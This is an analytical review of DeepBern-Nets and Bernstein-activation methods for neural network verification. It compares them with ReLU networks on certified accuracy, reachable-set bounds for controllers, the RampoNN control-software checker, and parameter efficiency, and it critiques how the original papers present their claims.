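The main test used fully connected classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. The networks had two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, with activations of degree 9. Each run searched a small box around a test image for the inputs on which the label's margin exceeded its median over the box, so these inputs filled about half of the box.

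No existing method covered Bernstein activations, so Albool and Shoukry adapted one that combines CROWN-style linear bounds with splitting of the input box. They also added an inner approximation, which the original method lacks. For each box, they doubled this baseline's budget with each run and kept the last run that took no longer than BernBRS.

Albool and Shoukry score each result by its inner ratio, the volume of the inner set divided by that of the true set, which they estimate from samples. A perfect score is 1. The baseline scored 0 in all 108 runs, and in 105 of them its outer set was the entire box, which rules nothing out. BernBRS's inner ratio, averaged over three images, ranged from 0.85 on a small MNIST network to 0.02 on a wide CIFAR-10 network. The table shows how the ratio falls as width increases, for networks with four hidden layers and boxes of radius 8/255.

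| Data and training | 100 neurons per layer | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, limited slopes | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| GTSRB, limited slopes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| GTSRB, certified training | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, limited slopes | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In the networks with limited slopes, the rise from each coefficient to the next must stay within narrow limits, and the weight matrices between hidden layers can't stretch some directions much more than others. At 500 neurons per layer, BernBRS did far better on these networks than on the ones with certified training. The way a Bernstein network is trained can therefore make a large difference even when the bounding method stays the same.

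The baseline's failure is only limited evidence against CROWN-style lines. The baseline made a median of 4,095 splits, but a box halved 12 times is still at full width in nearly all of its 784 or 3,072 dimensions. BernBRS made about 400 splits and could apply them to neurons. It also had the backward step and its own way of computing the lines. Albool and Shoukry changed all of these at once, so the test doesn't show how much the Bernstein coefficients contributed. They left out two stronger competitors, PREMAP and INVPROP, because the published versions handle only ReLU networks.

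### A simulated robot and a language model

Albool and Shoukry then applied BernBRS to HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. They trained a Bernstein controller with one hidden layer and approximated the simulator by linear equations along a recorded run. They then combined the controller and equations over 20 time steps, or one second, into a single Bernstein network with 40 layers. The extra neurons that carry the robot's state from step to step do not loosen the bounds, because a Bernstein polynomial with evenly spaced coefficients is exactly a straight line.

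They searched backwards from five recorded falls, in 200 runs with different starting times and box sizes. There were only 17 inputs, and 99.6% of BernBRS's splits were ordinary splits of the input box. The baseline still did worse, so splitting neurons can't be the main reason for BernBRS's advantage on this task. Even the baseline's first run that took longer than BernBRS didn't beat it on any of the 185 boxes where this comparison was possible. The certificates hold for the linear equations and the controller, but they don't cover the original simulator, whose behaviour can differ when, for example, a foot touches the ground at a different moment.

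The second study used TinyBERT, a small language model that Albool and Shoukry had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced its last block and classifier with a Bernstein network trained to imitate those parts. This student network gave the same label as TinyBERT on 99.2% of the test sentences. For 43 sentences that both models labelled correctly, BernBRS searched for changes to one word's internal representation that would keep the label. The boxes around these representations contained 6,321 alternative words, and BernBRS proved that 6,320 of them leave the student's label unchanged.

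TinyBERT itself kept its label for all 6,321 words, even when "ruthless" replaced "brutal" in a favourable review. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test contained no case in which a certificate for the student could have been wrong about TinyBERT. Albool and Shoukry state that their certificates apply only to the student and that TinyBERT remains unchecked.

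## Comparisons with ReLU networks

A designer choosing between Bernstein and ReLU activations has to compare two networks trained for the same task, one with each activation. This comparison rarely shows why one network does better, because both the networks and their bounds differ. A DeepBern-Net may reach a higher certified accuracy because Bern-IBP bounds it more tightly or because it has learned the task better.

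### Certified training on the SoK benchmark

For certified training, Khedr and Shoukry took their ReLU results from Li, Xie and Li's 2020 benchmark of certification methods, *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"). They rebuilt six of its architectures with Bernstein activations: three fully connected networks (FCNNa to FCNNc) and three convolutional ones (CNNa to CNNc). The comparison omits the benchmark's largest network, a convolutional one with about 200,000 neurons. Each cell below gives certified accuracy in percent, first for the DeepBern-Net and then for the ReLU network.

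| Architecture | Degree on MNIST, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNNa | 4, 3 | 72 / 68 | 31 / 25 | 38 / 33 | 28 / 27 |
| FCNNb | 8, 3 | 86 / 85 | 57 / 54 | 39 / 37 | 26 / 25 |
| FCNNc | 10, 10 | 80 / 80 | 51 / 22 | 36 / 32 | 31 / 30 |
| CNNa | 10, 12 | 95 / 95 | 82 / 88 | 45 / 46 | 31 / 34 |
| CNNb | 4, 8 | 95 / 94 | 77 / 85 | 49 / 49 | 37 / 35 |
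| CNNc | 2, 7 | 87 / 89 | 72 / 87 | 38 / 51 | 32 / 38 |

DeepBern-Nets score higher than their ReLU counterparts in 13 of the 24 pairs, the same in 3 and lower in 8. Fully connected DeepBern-Nets win 11 pairs and tie one, and all eight losses are on convolutional networks. The largest gain is on a fully connected network with seven hidden layers, where the DeepBern-Net scores 51% and the ReLU network 22%. The two largest losses are both on CNNc, where the DeepBern-Net scores 72% against 87% on MNIST and 38% against 51% on CIFAR-10.

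The number of wins overstates the DeepBern-Nets' advantage. Seven of their 13 wins are by one or two percentage points, compared with two of their eight losses. Averaged over all pairs, they lead by a quarter of a point, and without the 51-to-22 result they trail by one point. The most robust networks in the table are convolutional, and the best ReLU network equals or beats the best DeepBern-Net at every radius. Network size seems to be part of the problem. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, moving from CNNb to the larger CNNc raises the ReLU result from 49% to 51% but lowers the Bernstein result from 49% to 38%.

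The comparison gave each side an advantage. Khedr and Shoukry used the highest figure that any certifier in *SoK* had reached for each ReLU network, but certified their own networks with Bern-IBP alone. However, they could choose a different degree for each architecture and dataset, and ReLU has no such setting. The additional parameters hardly matter, since on MNIST the coefficients of FCNNa add only 200 parameters to 16,330. The training bounds also differed, as the ReLU networks were trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with CROWN-style bounds. The table therefore compares combinations of activation, training method and certifier.

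The comparison also omits the networks' accuracy on unperturbed images. A network can gain certified accuracy by giving up accuracy on these images, so without those figures no one can tell whether a DeepBern-Net with higher certified accuracy than a ReLU network offers a better tradeoff between the two or just a different one.

The preprint and the published paper contain the same 24 pairs but make different claims about them. In the preprint's abstract, Khedr and Shoukry claimed "state-of-the-art certified accuracy compared to ReLU networks". In the AAAI version, they removed that sentence and described the results as comparable. They also wrote that they did not claim the best results on these datasets, and that such results usually require very long training and sophisticated schedules for ε. They still used the phrase "state-of-the-art certified accuracy" in the passage that discusses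 the table, though "comparable" fits the numbers better.

### Certified training in 2026

ReLU networks have since done much better than DeepBern-Nets on three of the four tasks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced AD-CERT in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. This method trains a ReLU network using a "teacher", a second network already trained with PGD. One part of the loss trains the new network to give a perturbed image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The other part is the worst-case loss computed by IBP. They certify the trained network with α,β-CROWN.

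| Certified accuracy | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best DeepBern-Net of the six | 95% | 82% | 49% | 37% |
| Best 2020 ReLU network of the six | 95% | 88% | 51% | 38% |
| ReLU, plain IBP training | 98.26% | 93.80% | 55.99% | 35.28% |
| ReLU, AD-CERT | 98.53% | 93.98% | 65.08% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 98.14% | 93.40% | 56.94% | 40.39% |

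AD-CERT leads the best DeepBern-Net in certified accuracy by 3.5, 12 and 16 points at the first three radii. AD-CERT's accuracy on clean images is 99.25% and 98.85% on MNIST, and 79.21% and 53.69% on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the DeepBern-Net and the ReLU network from 2020 both have higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT. It would be odd for the 2020 network to beat a ReLU network trained with methods that had improved for six more years, so the two evaluations probably differ in a way that makes a gap of one or two points meaningless.

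The larger gaps can't be attributed to the activation alone either, since the architectures, training schedules and certifiers all differ. Khedr and Shoukry trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), without data augmentation. Still, the row for plain IBP training weakens the case for Bernstein activations in certified training. IBP takes as little compute as Bern-IBP, works on ReLU networks, and gives better results at three of the four radii when followed by a strong certifier. Tighter bounds also don't necessarily help during training. Melis and colleagues report that training with linear relaxations, which are tighter than IBP, consistently produces worse networks. They cite earlier work that attributes this to a loss that is less continuous and harder to optimize.

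SortNet is the most similar alternative to DeepBern-Nets because it was also designed to make certification easy. It is 1-Lipschitz, so no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the top score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, changing each input value by at most ε cannot change the predicted class. In the AAAI version, Khedr and Shoukry mention 1-Lipschitz networks but leave the comparison to future work.

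When training doesn't include any bounds, DeepBern-Nets look easier to certify than ReLU networks but much less robust. AD-CERT's teachers are ReLU networks trained with PGD, and for each of them α,β-CROWN failed to verify any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. Bern-IBP certified most MNIST images on PGD-trained DeepBern-Nets at ε = 0.1 within seconds. But PGD attacks succeeded on more than a fifth of the images on those networks, while the AD-CERT teacher for the same radius withstood AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, on 98.97%.

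Melis and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast did not include DeepBern-Nets in their comparison. The original comparison with ReLU networks and the others described below all come from Shoukry's group.

### Reachable sets of a quadrotor

The second test in the original paper uses a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose state is described by six numbers. Khedr and Shoukry modelled its motion with linear equations and trained ReLU and Bernstein networks to control it, using the same data, architectures and training procedure for both. They then bounded the set of states the drone could reach over six time steps, using CROWN and α-CROWN for the ReLU controllers and Bern-IBP for the Bernstein ones.

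They measured the error of each enclosure as

e = (V̂ − V)/V,

where V̂ is the volume of the enclosure and V is the volume of the set that the same controller really reaches, estimated from many simulated runs. Volume magnifies small errors in six dimensions: a box that is 10% too long on every side has an error of 1.1⁶ − 1, or 77%. In their plot, the Bernstein controllers have much smaller errors than the ReLU controllers, but they give no figures.

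This is the fairest of the original comparisons, because only the activation and its matching certifier changed. It is still hard to tell which of the two caused the difference in results. Bern-IBP ignores dependence between neurons, so its advantage over CROWN suggests the Bernstein controllers were easier to bound. Running plain IBP on the ReLU controllers would have helped test this.

The error measure also has the drawback that a larger enclosure can have a smaller error, because the error is relative to each controller's own reachable set. If two controllers reach sets of volume 1 and 2, and both enclosures are too large by 1, the errors are 100% and 50%, although the second enclosure is larger and more likely to overlap an obstacle. For safety, the enclosure's size and position matter more than its relative error.

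### Checking control software

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, November 2025) uses DeepBern-Nets to check control programs that contain no neural network. A program with k branches can follow kᴴ sequences of branches over H time steps, far too many to examine one by one, so RampoNN groups them into a tree. It uses a DeepBern-Net, trained on simulations, to predict how the physical system responds. A second DeepBern-Net converts the predicted states into a safety score, which is positive if the system meets its requirement and negative if it doesn't.

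If the lower bound on the score is positive for a whole branch of the tree, RampoNN discards the branch as safe. It hands undecided sequences to S-TaLiRo, an optimizer that searches for a concrete violation. This works with imperfect bounds, but if they are too loose, RampoNN discards almost nothing.

Bernstein activations have a cost here. The safety score consists of minimum and maximum operations, which a ReLU network can represent exactly. A Bernstein network has to approximate them, using the identity

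min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2

and a polynomial in place of the absolute value. With degree 2 on [−1, 1], for example, that polynomial is (1 + x²)/2, which is off by ½ at x = 0. RampoNN widens the final bounds by a limit on this error, and it also allows for the error of the model of the physical system, for which the user has to supply a limit.

Tsujio and colleagues studied a water tank whose level must not exceed 8 for 30 seconds, and a car engine that must keep the car's speed below 100 miles per hour or its own speed below 4,300 revolutions per minute. For each system they trained ReLU and Bernstein models of several sizes and measured how far the computed reachable set exceeded a sampled one. They bounded the ReLU models with α-CROWN. Some of their results follow, with test error given as the mean squared error of the predictions.

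| System and hidden layers | ReLU test error | ReLU excess volume | Bernstein degree | Bernstein test error | Bernstein excess volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, 3 × 128 | 0.616 | 324% | 3 | 0.025 | 88% |
| Tank, 4 × 1,024 | 0.695 | 21,927% | 4 | 0.025 | 150% |
| Engine, 3 × 256 | 0.319 | 293% | 3 | 0.248 | 135% |
| Engine, 4 × 2,048 | 0.143 | 847,053% | 8 | 0.001 | 1,691% |
| Engine, 5 × 2,048 | 0.437 | 1,870,008% | 8 | 0.001 | 1,901% |

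Bernstein models have tighter enclosures than ReLU models at every matching size, but the "orders of magnitude" improvement that Tsujio and colleagues report appears only on large networks. On the smallest networks, the Bernstein models' excess volume is 3.7 times smaller for the tank and 2.2 times smaller for the engine. A developer choosing a ReLU network would pick one of the smallest, because the larger tank models predict no better. The tank error also stays near 0.6 or above at every size, which suggests that the ReLU models trained poorly despite an extensive search over training settings.

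Two figures in the text of *RampoNN* contradict its tables. The text gives the excess volume of the largest engine model as 19.0082%, but the table gives 1,900.82%, which means the enclosure is about 20 times the sampled volume. The text also says that a small DeepBern-Net outperformed ReLU networks with over 10,000 times as many parameters, but the largest parameter ratio in the tank table is 89.

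The group then ran the whole search with horizons from 2 to 10 steps and a three-hour limit. S-TaLiRo on its own found no deeply nested violations in that time. A ReLU version of RampoNN left nearly every sequence undecided and found no violations. Rampo, the group's earlier tool, which refines its tree of sequences without neural networks, found a few. RampoNN found the most, and at 10 steps it was the only tool to find the deeply nested violations in the engine program. RampoNN also helped repair a simple engine controller. It found a violation in 40 seconds, then another in the corrected version in just over a minute. After a second correction, a 17-minute run found none, although the optimizer's search can miss violations.

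Tsujio and colleagues report in their abstract that RampoNN accelerates the search "by up to 98.27%", but they don't explain how they calculated this or which tool they compared it with. The search is up to about 58 times as fast if the figure means 98.27% less time, or up to about twice as fast if it means 98.27% more speed.

### Training time and network size

Bernstein activations slow down each training step. Khedr and Shoukry report that computing the intervals adds 0.2 to 5 times the original training time, depending on the polynomial degree and the size of the network. In most of their tests, the time per epoch grew roughly in proportion to the degree.

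Albool and colleagues reduced this overhead in 2026 by using fixed intervals and custom code for the activation's derivative. Each epoch still took about 1.5 to 2 times as long as with ReLU, but their Bernstein networks often needed fewer epochs, so total training time could be lower. With 150 layers of 256 neurons, training on HIGGS took 6,359 seconds for a degree-9 Bernstein network and 7,723 seconds for a ReLU network. With 5 layers of 16 neurons, the Bernstein network was slower, taking 405 seconds compared with 233 for ReLU. The largest Bernstein network needed 14.1 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 9.2 for ReLU.

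The same study claims that a DeepBern-Net with 72,578 parameters beat a ReLU network with 9.8 million at separating rare signal events from background among the 11 million collisions in the HIGGS dataset. The comparison uses AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random signal event above a random background event.

| Network on HIGGS | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 5 layers of 128, degree 3 | 72,578 | 0.8729 |
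| ReLU, 5 layers of 128 | 70,018 | 0.8638 |
| ReLU, 5 layers of 256 | 271,106 | 0.8692 |
| ReLU, 50 layers of 256 | 3,231,746 | 0.8671 |
| ReLU, 150 layers of 256 | 9,810,946 | 0.8692 |

The claimed 99.3% reduction in parameters depends on which ReLU network is used for comparison. For each ReLU architecture, Albool and colleagues took the best of three runs, then searched 240 DeepBern-Nets of all sizes and degrees for the smallest one with a higher AUC. Under this rule, making a ReLU network larger without improving it increases the reduction. The 99.3% figure comes from a comparison with a ReLU network of 9.8 million parameters. Another ReLU network has the same AUC with only 271,106 parameters, and the reduction relative to that one is 73.2%. This is still substantial, and on HIGGS the small DeepBern-Net also outscored every ReLU network in the study.

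The effect of the rule is even clearer on SUSY, a second set of simulated collisions, where ReLU networks of all sizes scored almost the same. One with 9.8 million parameters scored 0.8773, as did one with 15,458 parameters and no residual connections, and one with only 1,426 parameters scored 0.8759. A DeepBern-Net with 2,226 parameters scored 0.8775. The study compares it with the 9.8-million-parameter network and reports a 100.0% reduction in parameters, after rounding. With 240 candidates and a margin of 0.0002, chance may have decided which DeepBern-Net qualified.

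The reduction in parameters also depends on the performance measure. Compared with the HIGGS ReLU network with 15 layers of 256 neurons, the reduction is 92.2% by AUC but 5.6% by training loss. At the smallest size, 5 layers of 16 neurons, the DeepBern-Nets that outperformed the ReLU networks needed 20 to 22% more parameters.

Albool and colleagues also trained networks with three other fixed activations, Leaky ReLU, SELU and GeLU, which scored about the same as ReLU. They conclude that the advantage comes from learning the polynomial rather than from smoothness. But they tested no other learnable activation, so the Bernstein form may not be essential.

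This study did not measure certification. A smaller network should often be easier to bound, but a better fit doesn't guarantee tighter bounds. In the engine tests of *RampoNN*, raising the polynomial degree from 4 to 8 in a network with four layers of 2,048 neurons cut the prediction error from 0.239 to 0.001, but the excess volume of the reachable set rose from 669% to 1,691%.
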